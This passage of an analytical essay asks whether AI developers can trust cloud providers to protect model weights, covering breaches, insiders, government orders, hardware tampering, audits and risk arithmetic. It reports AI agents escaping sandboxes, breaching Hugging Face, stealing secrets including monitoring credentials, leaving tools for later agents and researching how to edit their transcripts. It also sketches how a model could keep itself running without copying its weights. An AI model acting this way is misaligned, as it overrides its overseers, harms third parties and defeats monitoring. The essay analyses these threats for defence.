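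Email is much easier to steal than weights. Anyone with a valid pass could open the mailboxes over the internet, whereas a developer can keep weights behind private network links and further checks. Microsoft is confident that Storm-0558 used the key only on Exchange Online, but the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system.

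Two years later, a researcher found a flaw that came closer to AI infrastructure. On July 14, 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema reported that he could act as any user in practically any organisation that used Entra ID, the identity service that OpenAI said in 2024 it was using for its research clusters. The only likely exceptions were organisations in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for governments. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that an internal type of pass, which Microsoft's services use to communicate with each other, also worked across the boundaries between customers. An attacker could have become an organisation's top administrator and then granted themselves rights over everything it kept in Azure. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

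No customer could have prevented this with stricter settings, because these passes ignored customers' login policies. An attacker could also have read an organisation's user lists, security settings and device keys without leaving a trace in its logs. Changes would usually have left a record, but it would have looked as if a real administrator had made them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days and found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused it. Mollema tested it only on accounts he was allowed to use. This was a vulnerability rather than an intrusion like Storm-0558, so it is weaker evidence that attackers get into providers. It is more useful as evidence about the defences, because someone using the flaw against a cluster like OpenAI's would still have had to change permissions to reach the weights, and the developer might have noticed that change. Any restriction on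 network locations that didn't depend on Entra ID might also have held.

### Employees and former employees

A provider's employees already have access that an outsider would have to steal, and how much they have depends on their job. A technician can take a drive full of encrypted data, while someone who runs the control plane might be able to change a tenant's network rules or copy a running machine. In one of the clusters that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave full authority over every machine. An employee who misused that key could have bypassed all the tenant's approvals.

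The provider's own procedures are the main defence against improper access by its staff. The provider can require two people for sensitive actions, give staff access only for a limited time, and have a separate team review what they did. The tenant would struggle to notice improper access, since it may look like maintenance.

Employees of large providers can steal AI secrets. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. According to prosecutors, he uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account over about a year. But the secrets were Google's own, and the case doesn't show that he could access customers' data.

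The 2019 breach at the bank Capital One resulted from the bank's own mistakes, not from a compromise of its cloud provider, AWS. Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied data on about 106 million people from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. She had left AWS years earlier and didn't use its internal access. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let her obtain credentials that the bank had given too much authority. The bank learned of the theft only when an outsider emailed it about four months later.

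By the definition, Amazon wasn't compromised, because its storage service worked as intended and released the data to credentials that the bank's policy allowed. But a provider that enforces its customers' rules correctly can still make it easy for them to write bad ones. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon had known its design made this kind of mistake dangerous, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In November 2019, AWS introduced a safer version of the feature that had given out the credentials.

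The Capital One case also affects how to count provider compromises. A list of breaches "involving AWS" would include it, but a developer that configured its firewall properly would not have shared the bank's risk. A developer has no such control over a breach of the provider itself, such as Storm-0558's breach of Microsoft.

### When the company itself decides, or a government orders it

If the provider's leaders want the weights, its internal rules can't be relied on, because the leaders can change them. They could have staff copy the weights from a running machine or alter the hypervisor to do it. The remaining defences are those the provider can't override. Keys held outside the cloud are one example, but they protect only the stored copy. Confidential computing is meant to protect the running copy as well, but in November 2026 researchers described two attacks that let a hostile host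 take data from AMD's protected virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

There is no public evidence that a hyperscaler's leaders have ever taken a tenant's model. Leaders who did this would risk lawsuits and the trust of every other customer, and they would need the staff who carried out the order to stay silent. But the largest providers also sell their own AI models, which could give them a motive. People have publicly disputed whether Anthropic's security commitment covered executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

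Governments can get data from a provider without hacking it. US law allows the authorities, with a judge's approval, to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft about this power. The witnesses were Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025).

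The inquiry asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, PPC Land reports. The question concerned data that Microsoft holds through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux answered, "No, I can't guarantee that," in Brussels Signal's translation (2025). He added that such a transfer had never happened. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that the two witnesses also repeated the company's promise to challenge any US demand for the data.

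Carniaux described a legal possibility that applies to every US provider. From the tenant's side, a provider that obeyed such a court order would be compromised, because its storage service would release data to someone the tenant's policy didn't allow. The tenant might not find out if the order also barred the provider from telling anyone.

The risk that a government orders the cloud provider to give it access adds little for an American developer, because the US government could send the order to the developer directly. The main difference is that the developer would then know about the order and could contest it. The risk is larger for a European developer that rents from an American company, or for an American developer whose machines are in a country with different rules about who may inspect them.

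Keys held outside the cloud would protect the stored weights from such an order, but not the copy in a running machine's memory. The French testimony did not cover an order to read memory, which would require the company to do much more than copy a disk.

### Hardware and firmware that someone has altered

An attacker may also alter the equipment before the tenant starts using it. The change can come from a manufacturer, someone who intercepts a delivery, or a previous customer. It may survive every software update, and the tenant's programs can't reliably detect it because they run on the altered equipment.

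Nanos and colleagues found a plausible way for a previous customer to do this. Many AI clusters use a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The provider uses the card to enforce each customer's firewall and keep customers' traffic apart. The maker's default settings treat the server's administrator as trusted. In a bare-metal cloud, the administrator is often the customer, who may therefore be able to alter the card meant to restrict them.

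When the customer leaves, the provider normally wipes the server and installs fresh software, but this doesn't wipe the card. The testers found at least one server where a tenant could reach the card's internal computer, though they didn't report finding an altered card. In the example cluster, an altered card could ignore the egress limit or send traffic to a new destination. If the machines encrypted their traffic before it reached the card, the card would see only encrypted data. A provider can prevent tampering by locking the card so that the server can't alter it and reinstalling the card's firmware between customers. Bare-metal tenants in particular have reason to ask whether their provider does this.

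Governments do tamper with hardware, though their use of it against hyperscalers has not been proven. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment and installed surveillance tools before sending the equipment on. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips in servers that reached Amazon and Apple. Both companies denied it in detail, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Such cases are hard to count because the public record can look the same whether an implant succeeded or never existed.

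### How often it has happened

The Cyber Safety Review Board alone mentions four intrusions into the systems of Google and Microsoft. In 2009, attackers stole intellectual property from Google and got into some Gmail accounts. Storm-0558, a state-backed group, entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 and its customers' email in 2023. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group working for a different state had reached its corporate email, source code and internal systems.

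Only the 2009 and 2023 cases clearly meet the definition of provider compromise, because in both the attackers got into customers' accounts. The other two show that capable states could get inside Microsoft, but not that they could control what separates its customers. They still count somewhat against the assumption that a provider is not compromised, because an attacker would want source code and identity data before attempting something larger.

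In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test and gained administrator control of several of its clusters. Hugging Face contained them two days later. This was a real attack on a hosting company's working systems rather than a demonstration, but Hugging Face is not a hyperscaler, so the incident is weak evidence of how hard it would be to do the same to Google.

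Microsoft's record isn't a reliable guide to its rivals' risk. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the 2023 Microsoft intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. L1TF Reloaded describes an attack that could read secrets in a neighbouring virtual machine at Google but not at Amazon. A developer estimating its own risk needs to consider its specific provider and, at a smaller one, probably the specific cluster.

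The publicly known cases are a lower bound on the number of compromises. The 2023 intrusion might have gone on much longer if the State Department hadn't bought an expensive licence and written its own alert. Providers don't always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers don't need to act on them. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised this practice because it leaves customers unable to judge the risk. An attacker who carefully exploited L1TF Reloaded or the Entra ID flaw might have left no trace for the victim to find.

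It is harder to say whether the problem is getting worse. Three serious escapes from KVM in five months could mean that it is, but more people and AI systems are also now looking for such flaws. Nanos and colleagues expected AI to have caused a surge in reported vulnerabilities and mostly didn't find one. They saw the clearest rise among companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, but noted that these companies have an incentive to advertise their fixes. Finding an old flaw also makes the cloud safer once providers have patched it, though until then anyone who knows about it can exploit it.

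The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two leaked models is consistent with that finding, because weights can leak without a break-in. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, happened after Meta had given the weights to outside researchers, and no cloud provider was to blame. None of the flaws that researchers reported at Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and the neoclouds in 2026 is known to have exposed a frontier developer's weights.

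A clean record over a short period proves less than it seems to. Suppose that frontier weights have so far spent 30 host-years in rented clusters, where a host-year is one provider holding one developer's weights for a year. The figure is invented, but the industry is young enough for the true one to be small. If the chance of a theft through the provider is p per host-year, and every theft becomes public, the chance of having seen none is

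(1 − p)³⁰

If every theft became public, a theft rate of 2% a year would leave a 55% chance of no reported thefts. That chance falls below 5% only at rates above about 9.5% a year. If only one theft in five became public, even a rate of 48% a year would be compatible with the record. Doubling either the number of host-years without a reported theft or the share of thefts that become public would roughly halve that 48% limit.

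## When the AI model inside the cluster is the attacker

Humans carried out the recorded thefts, but a model could also try to copy its own weights out of the cluster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the risk of the company's own models "hacking out" of its systems alongside the older risk of weight theft.

A language model only produces text, but developers connect it to software that runs some of that text as commands on a computer, so that the model can write and test programs. A model that works this way is called an agent, and many copies can run at once. An agent that starts attacking its surroundings is already inside the cluster, so it doesn't have to break in first as a human thief would.

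### An assumption that the attacker can make false

Suppose the developer of the example cluster wants to show that its newest model can't get its own weights out. If the developer's own controls work, the rest of the argument has three premises:

1. The weights stay in the cluster if the provider's isolation holds.
2. That isolation holds against attackers up to some level of ability.
3. The model is below that level.

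When the attacker is the model itself, its skill at breaking into the cloud provider can rise with each training run. An estimate of the risk that was sound last month may therefore be wrong after the next run. With human thieves, the developer can treat the risk of a provider compromise as independent of what it trains. Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service to read officials' messages, and presumably would have done so whatever models anyone kept on Azure. Some groups might break into a provider specifically to steal weights, but training a better model doesn't make them more skilled.

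Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the provider has a 2% chance of being compromised and the model has a 10% chance of trying to get its weights out. If the two are unrelated, both happen in 0.2% of years. But if a model that tries has a 50% chance of breaking the provider's isolation itself, the chance of both is 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or 5.1%, about 25 times as high. A developer that assumes an uncompromised provider is in effect setting that 50% to zero, although that chance is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

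The model also starts with access that an outside attacker has to gain first. The researchers who recovered a web server's key on Google's cloud needed a virtual machine on the same hardware as their target, whereas an agent's code already runs on machines that the developer rents. Renting whole machines keeps other customers away from the weights, but it doesn't keep out the developer's own workloads. On a bare-metal machine, an agent with full control of the operating system has no hypervisor between it and the hardware, so the provider has to contain it with firmware, network cards and the network.

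### What OpenAI's models did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never planned to release. To see their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards, in isolated sandboxes without direct internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents later talked to each other mostly about those 198.

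From July 8, agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. They also used that service to leave each other messages. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers there. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A developer that tests one agent at a time may therefore underestimate what its cluster has to withstand.

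Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. By July 19, they had administrator control of a research cluster in the company's cloud environment and had read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also used stolen credentials to open new connections between OpenAI's cloud environment and the internet, which may have exposed a few internal systems.

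None of these published accounts reports a compromise of the cloud provider. OpenAI controlled the environment as a tenant, and the cloud seems to have carried out requests made with valid credentials, much as Amazon's did in the Capital One breach. This is somewhat reassuring about the provider, but an uncompromised provider does little to protect the cluster from an agent with enough of the tenant's authority. Such an agent can rewrite the tenant's network rules, and the provider will enforce the new ones.

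The agents also took over a customer's workload at Modal, another company that rents out computing power. Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". That is mild evidence in the provider's favour, since the agents had full control inside the customer's container and used it for several days. But they may never have tried to break out, because they were looking for test answers and a place from which to attack Hugging Face.

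OpenAI is the main source for what happened inside the company. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings. METR also conducted a review with a researcher from Redwood Research, but it did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Whether the model is still too weak

OpenAI has since built a model that is better at hacking, GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

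Experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that both had extra defences. In each, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The browser attack ran commands on the computer outside the browser, and the operating system attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's strongest models escaped from lightweight virtual machines and found flaws in almost every remaining service with limited internet access. The models had been told to attack OpenAI's training environment and were sometimes given its source code.

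None of these targets was a hyperscaler's hypervisor or control plane, but some were similar. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) says the operating-system flaws were in the kernel, the system's core. KVM, the basis of Amazon's and Google's hypervisors, is part of the Linux kernel. But providers can strengthen the software they build on, as Amazon did with KVM. They can also use models like Astra to find their own flaws before attackers do, which would mean an attacker needs to be more capable.

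Anthropic's results are more reassuring. The company searched records of recent internal tests in which pre-release models worked inside its sandbox software, and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. The models did exploit some incorrect settings, but without compromising anything outside. However, most agents in ordinary tests have no reason to attack the sandbox, so these records are better evidence of how often models break out than of whether they could. To test whether they could, Anthropic also tells pre-release models to try to escape from its virtual machines, and it patches the flaws they find.

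In 2024, a developer could reasonably assume its model was too weak to break a large cloud provider's isolation. A developer whose model has a Critical rating needs evidence for that assumption, and tests on browsers, operating systems and the developer's own sandboxes provide only part of it.

### Whether the model would try

A developer could instead argue that its model would not attack the provider even if it could. OpenAI has some evidence for this. It gave models the hardest tasks from the July test, in a simulated setting with decoy systems that a cheating model might attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

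This is a large improvement, but it was measured with only one kind of temptation, and a model may break out for reasons other than to gain freedom. The agents in July did so while trying to pass a test. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models got into real computer systems during security exercises because someone had left internet access open. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that they explained away signs to the contrary. A model could also attack a real hypervisor because it mistakenly believed the hypervisor was simulated.

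Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, with older models. InfoQ notes that Astra's safety documentation reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

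### Stopping the model

The most reliable way to prevent a model from attacking the cluster is to stop running it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It paused its largest run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

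TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. The model gained limited internet access. According to DIGIT, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. In that time, the example cluster's egress limit would let out about a thousandth of the weights. OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defences by October 23, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

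A pause has to cover every copy of the model, and that can be hard to check. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads using the research model and closely related models. On July 29, they shut down one more version, which had been getting little traffic.

Stopping a model also leaves the tools it stored in place. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had stored in a shared service, and used them to regain administrator access to that service without repeating the original break-in. An agent that had obtained a cloud provider's credentials could leave them for later agents in the same way, so a developer needs to replace every exposed key before starting the next model.

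### Whether the weights could have left unnoticed

After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, people argued online about whether the research model might have copied itself out. OpenAI's summary describes how the company quarantined the weights afterwards but doesn't address whether a copy had already left. Nobody has presented evidence that one had.

Those who thought it unlikely that the weights had left mostly relied on how developers arrange their machines. The weights sit on inference servers, which calculate the model's answers. An agent's commands run on different machines, and another program passes text between the two. An agent that takes over the machine where its commands run therefore doesn't find its own weights there. It would have to reach the inference servers, which developers guard more closely, and then move a very large amount of data past the egress limits. Moving through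 a company's internal systems should also set off more alarms than leaving a sandbox. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face barely changed the chance that the weights had left.

The separation is the strongest of these points, and the July incident is consistent with it. The cluster that the agents took over supported the virtual machines they worked in, and OpenAI hasn't said that the cluster held weights. But a separation that depends on network rules and identities is weaker against agents with administrator rights and hundreds of stolen secrets. The chance that the weights were copied out must have been higher after July 19 than before, even if it was still low.

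The argument that relies on alarms is weaker. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had missed the original escape for days. OpenAI's fuller account, published in August, is worse in one respect, because it shows that some alarms had worked. In late May, a team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. Moving terabytes of weights might well have set off an alarm too, but someone would still have had to recognise what it meant.

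OpenAI's failure to find a theft is strong evidence against one only if OpenAI was likely to notice it. Suppose there was a 1% chance, before anyone looked, that the weights had been stolen. Finding nothing lowers that to about 0.1% if OpenAI would have detected a theft nine times out of ten, but only to about 0.5% if it would have detected one half the time. Some critics also doubted the logs, since the attackers were skilled and OpenAI was using AI to investigate. METR found that agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

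The critics also said that after every escape, an AI developer should have to show that the worst did not happen, as companies in other dangerous industries must, rather than argue about how likely it was. That seems fair where the records exist. For a rented cluster, the developer would need to show who read the files containing the weights and how much data left the inference servers, and some of those records come from the provider. If the model could have tampered with the provider's systems, the provider's records are not enough on their own.

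One commenter suggested that a model could keep itself running without moving its weights. It could copy the small program that turns its text into actions, run the copy elsewhere, and use stolen credentials to send requests to the weights in the cluster. Egress records would not reveal this, because the traffic would be ordinary text, a few gigabytes at most, and would stay within every limit on outgoing data. To catch it, a developer would have to track who is using its accelerators, including through accounts that look legitimate.

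## What an assessment of the provider can and cannot establish

A developer can read its own logs and question its own staff, but not a cloud provider's. It learns about the provider mainly from auditors, consultants, outside researchers and the provider itself, and it can run a few tests from the machines it rents. Each kind of evidence can reveal some provider compromises and is nearly useless for detecting others.

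### Who examines what

| Evidence | What it covers | Who examines it, and with what access | Period | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Whether security procedures exist and staff follow them | An accounting firm paid by the provider, using documents, interviews and samples of records | One date, or usually 3 to 12 months | Lax procedures that would help an intruder or a dishonest employee |
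| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company manages security risks | A certification body paid by the provider, using documents and interviews | Three years, with yearly checks | Much the same, in less detail |
| FedRAMP authorisation | Controls that the US government requires | An approved assessor, who also runs scans and a penetration test | Before approval, then regularly | Lax procedures and some known flaws |
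| Design review | How a system is meant to work | Consultants, usually with internal documents | One version of the design | Powers that the design gives to employees |
| Penetration test | Whether testers can break into agreed targets | Hired testers, sometimes with source code or an internal account | Usually a few weeks | Flaws and weak logins |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the products that the provider lists | Anyone, usually with a customer's access | Continuous | Flaws between tenants or in the control plane |
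| Search for intruders | Logs, disks and memory | The provider's staff or hired investigators | As far back as the records go | Outsiders, dishonest employees, sometimes altered firmware |
| Contractual promise | Nothing, unless the customer has a right to audit | Nobody | The length of the contract | What the provider knows and may lawfully disclose |
| Developer's own tests | Isolation, network rules and logs, seen from inside | The developer, with a tenant's access | Whenever it likes | Flaws and wrong settings that affect its own machines |

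American accountants set the criteria for SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 is an international standard, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services its agencies use. All three mostly test whether a company follows good procedures. For example, to check that managers approved all employee access to customers' systems, an auditor might pick 25 of the year's access grants and find an approval for each. But if 1% of all grants had no approval, a sample of 25 would still include none of them 78% of the time. This check also can't detect an intruder who forges a login, because doing so creates no access grant.

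Microsoft held certificates of all three kinds while Storm-0558 was reading its customers' email in 2023. Certificates are still useful, because regular audits make outdated software and forgotten accounts less likely, and faults like those caused much of the trouble at the neoclouds. But an auditor looking for missing approvals has little chance of finding a stolen signing key. A certificate also covers only the services and sites listed in its scope, so a developer renting a new building full of accelerators should check that the building is included.

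Penetration testers and bounty hunters look for flaws directly, within rules that protect other customers. AWS lets customers attack the machines they rent, within limits, but not the infrastructure underneath. L1TF Reloaded reports attacks on Google's and Amazon's hypervisors that required the companies' prior agreement. Outside testers can find flaws the provider didn't know about, but they can't see how its technicians handle drives.

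A search for intruders is the most direct way to find a compromise that has already happened, but it can miss one if it leaves out the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident in this way. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models got into real systems and found three, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

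Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Checking whether a search finds known cases again is a good way to test it. The second search found all four known incidents. If its chance of catching each one had been below 47%, its chance of catching all four would have been below 5% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So it probably catches about half of such incidents or more, although Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A provider looking for spies in its control plane seldom has four known cases to test its search on. L1TF Reloaded describes months of attacks by researchers on their own machines at Google and Amazon, which neither company's monitoring noticed.

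A contract gives the provider a reason to be careful and may oblige it to report a breach, but the provider can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. Cloud contracts also usually cap damages, and compensation can't undo the theft of weights.

The developer's own tests are easy to run and underrated. The developer can try to send harmless data to a forbidden destination, make a small change to a network rule and see whether the logs record it, or leave a decoy password where only an intruder would look. If the forbidden transfer fails, the provider is enforcing the rule against an ordinary tenant, but the developer still doesn't know whether someone with access to the control plane could lift it.

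These methods are all poor at revealing a decision by the provider's leaders or a secret government order. The large providers publish counts of the government demands they receive, but for US national security demands they are allowed to give only broad ranges. A developer would probably learn that its weights were involved only if an employee spoke out or the order expired.

### NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System

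AWS makes an unusually strong promise about what its own staff can access. Most of the machines it rents out run on the Nitro System, which combines a small hypervisor with separate cards for storage, networking and management. AWS claims that its employees cannot log in to the host, the physical machine that runs a tenant's virtual machines. It also claims that no administrative command can reach customers' data on the host, and that employees cannot reach customers' data on the host's own disks or on encrypted network disks.

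If the claims are true, they remove one of the more ordinary dangers to the example cluster. An AWS engineer who wanted the weights might be able to shut down the machine that held them, but could not log in and read its memory. Someone who stole that engineer's password would face the same restriction.

According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022 to review the architecture of its Nitro system. The review focused on specific claims about Nitro's APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends the system commands. NCC Group published its report in May 2023, and AWS quotes the main finding, that there were "no gaps" in the system that would compromise the claims.

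NCC Group's finding begins with the words "As a matter of design", which limit its scope, but people who cite it in arguments about AI security sometimes leave them out. An architecture review checks whether a system would have the claimed property if it were built as designed. It can catch a maintenance command that shows an engineer the contents of a customer's memory, but is much less likely to catch a programming mistake, a stolen key or a card that doesn't match its specification. The escapes from KVM in 2026 all relied on mistakes, not on a design that let virtual machines read their host's memory.

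The review is therefore most useful as evidence against abuse by individual employees. It also provides some evidence about outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account can do only what that employee could. It does not protect a tenant whose own credentials are stolen, as Capital One's were in 2019.

The claims also describe only the current system, which AWS can change. AWS writes and approves updates to the Nitro software, so its leaders could in principle add the access that employees now lack, and a government could try to force them to. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the case didn't settle how far such an order can go.

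The claims above are about hosts and don't mention accelerators, whose memory holds most of a running AI model's weights. NCC Group's report is also older than some of the most important chips. AWS made Trainium2, an accelerator that Anthropic uses for Claude, generally available only in December 2024. Nitro may well restrict access to accelerators as strictly as access to the host, since employees would normally have to go through the host to reach them, but a review of AWS's API claims in 2022 and 2023 could not establish this for later chips.

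Physical access is more contentious. In online arguments, some people have cited Nitro as proof that even someone in the data hall couldn't get the weights, because the restrictions are built into the hardware and no account can override them. Others replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often succeeded, and that a moderately skilled team could probably read the weights from a running rack. NCC Group's finding doesn't settle this, because a person who opens the machine isn't using its APIs. The critics haven't demonstrated such an attack on a Nitro machine, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the weights are safe.

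AWS paid for the review and chose the claims. The payment is the smaller concern, since NCC Group would damage its own business by approving claims that turned out to be false. But a company that chooses the claims will naturally ask for a review of the parts it is proud of.

L1TF Reloaded describes an attack on running machines that worked on Google's cloud but obtained no sensitive data on AWS. The attacker was a hostile customer on the same machine rather than a provider employee, so the result supports a different part of the provider assumption from the one NCC Group examined. It also shows that an AWS design decision worked in practice, which an architecture review can't show.

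Some of the best public evidence about Google comes from a successful attack, which the company allowed and then protected against. For Microsoft, it comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's government-backed inquiry after a breach. Neither is directly comparable with a review that a company orders before anything has gone wrong, so ranking the three companies by these documents would favor whichever had not been investigated. A developer choosing between them would do better to ask each for the same thing, such as a test of the exact accelerator machines it plans to rent.

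### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its provider is compromised. It commissions a test that catches 60% of compromises and never raises a false alarm. These numbers, like the others in this part, are invented.

Out of 1,000 such providers, 50 are compromised and 950 are sound. The test catches 30 of the compromised ones and passes the other 20, along with all 950 sound ones. So 20 of the 970 providers that pass are compromised, or about 2.1%. In general, if p is the chance of a compromise before the test and s is the share of compromises that the test would catch, the chance after a clean result is

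p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If the test would catch only 10% of compromises, the chance of a compromise after a clean result is about 4.5%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. Someone who hears only that the testers found no compromise can't tell what share of compromises their test would have caught.

| Share of compromises the test would catch | Chance that a provider that passed is compromised | Chance that at least one of three is |
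|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that the developer keeps its weights with three providers whose risks are independent. But the providers share some risks, since Amazon and Google both based their hypervisors on KVM and all the large providers buy processors from the same few companies. If each provider's risk is still 2.1%, shared flaws would make it somewhat less likely that at least one is compromised but more likely that several are compromised at once.

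A single percentage also doesn't show which compromises a test can catch. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from flaws in the isolation between tenants, and the other 3 from intruders, employees, orders and altered hardware. A penetration test that found every isolation flaw but nothing else would lower the risk only to about 3.1%. Repeating the test every month would keep new flaws out but would never bring the risk below that level. The money for a tenth penetration test would be better spent on a first inspection of the firmware.

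For the same reason, a second clean result may not lower the risk any further. If two tests each catch 60% of compromises and miss the rest independently, only 16% of compromises escape both, and the risk after two clean results is about 0.8%. If both tests rely on the same falsified logs, they miss the same compromises, and the risk stays at 2.1%, as it was after one clean result.

A clean result also loses value over time. If a sound provider has a 3% chance of becoming compromised over the next year, and nobody discovers the compromises that the test missed, the risk rises from 2.1% back to 5% by the end of that year. NCC Group's finding was more than three years old in late 2026. It concerns a design, and designs change more slowly than the presence of intruders, so it is probably less outdated than a search for intruders from the same month would be. However, AWS has introduced new hardware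 since.

The hardest number to estimate is s. A provider could plant harmless flaws or fake traces of an intruder and count how many the testers find. If they find 6 out of 10, the best estimate is 60%, but with so small a trial the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A clean assessment would then lower the developer's 5% to somewhere between 0.6% and 3.7%. Even this is probably optimistic, because a real spy's traces are harder to find than planted ones.

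### Why a failed attack shows less than a successful one

L1TF Reloaded needed only one working attack to show that isolation on the Google machines it tested didn't work as stated. The attack obtained the web server's key, so nobody had to estimate how many flaws the researchers would have caught. A failed attack would have shown only that people with their skill, tools and patience couldn't get in that way on that version of the software.

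The result of an assessment can depend entirely on how long the tester keeps trying. An attempt at L1TF Reloaded took 14 hours on average, so a tester who stopped after a working day would often have reported that Google's machine was secure. Januscape was in KVM for 16 years, and everyone who tested KVM in that time and missed it got a clean result, at least in that respect.

A demonstrated attack shows only that the provider could not be relied on for particular machines during a particular period, so the developer has to check whether its own machines were among them. Google added a layer of protection after L1TF Reloaded, and the demonstration doesn't prove that the repaired machines are unsafe. The DigitalOcean flaw affected only AMD hosts with one feature switched on.

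An alarm doesn't prove that an attack succeeded. If the 60% test also raised a false alarm at 5% of sound providers, the chance of a real compromise after an alarm would be only 39%. Staff who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a true one, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026 when they traced suspicious activity to a test and let it continue. A copied key or a file that someone shouldn't have been able to read is much harder to dismiss.

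A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the testers start with an advantage. A provider could give them source code and an operator's account, then ask them to try to read a tenant's memory. If they fail, an outsider who would first have to steal such an account would probably fail too. A failed attack from the public internet does not show what an intruder could do once inside.

An assessment is also more useful if the testers resemble the attacker. When the attacker might be the developer's own model, the best available tester may be the same model. OpenAI used its strongest models this way in October 2026, and besides escaping from virtual machines, they found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could order this test because the target was its own training environment. To test a hyperscaler's control plane with the same models, it would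 need permission from the provider, which might reasonably fear that a successful attack would harm its other customers. Testing a replica with no customers on it would be safer, but the replica might not reproduce every flaw in the real control plane. The result would also be out of date once the developer trained a more capable model.

### The case for trusting a hyperscaler anyway

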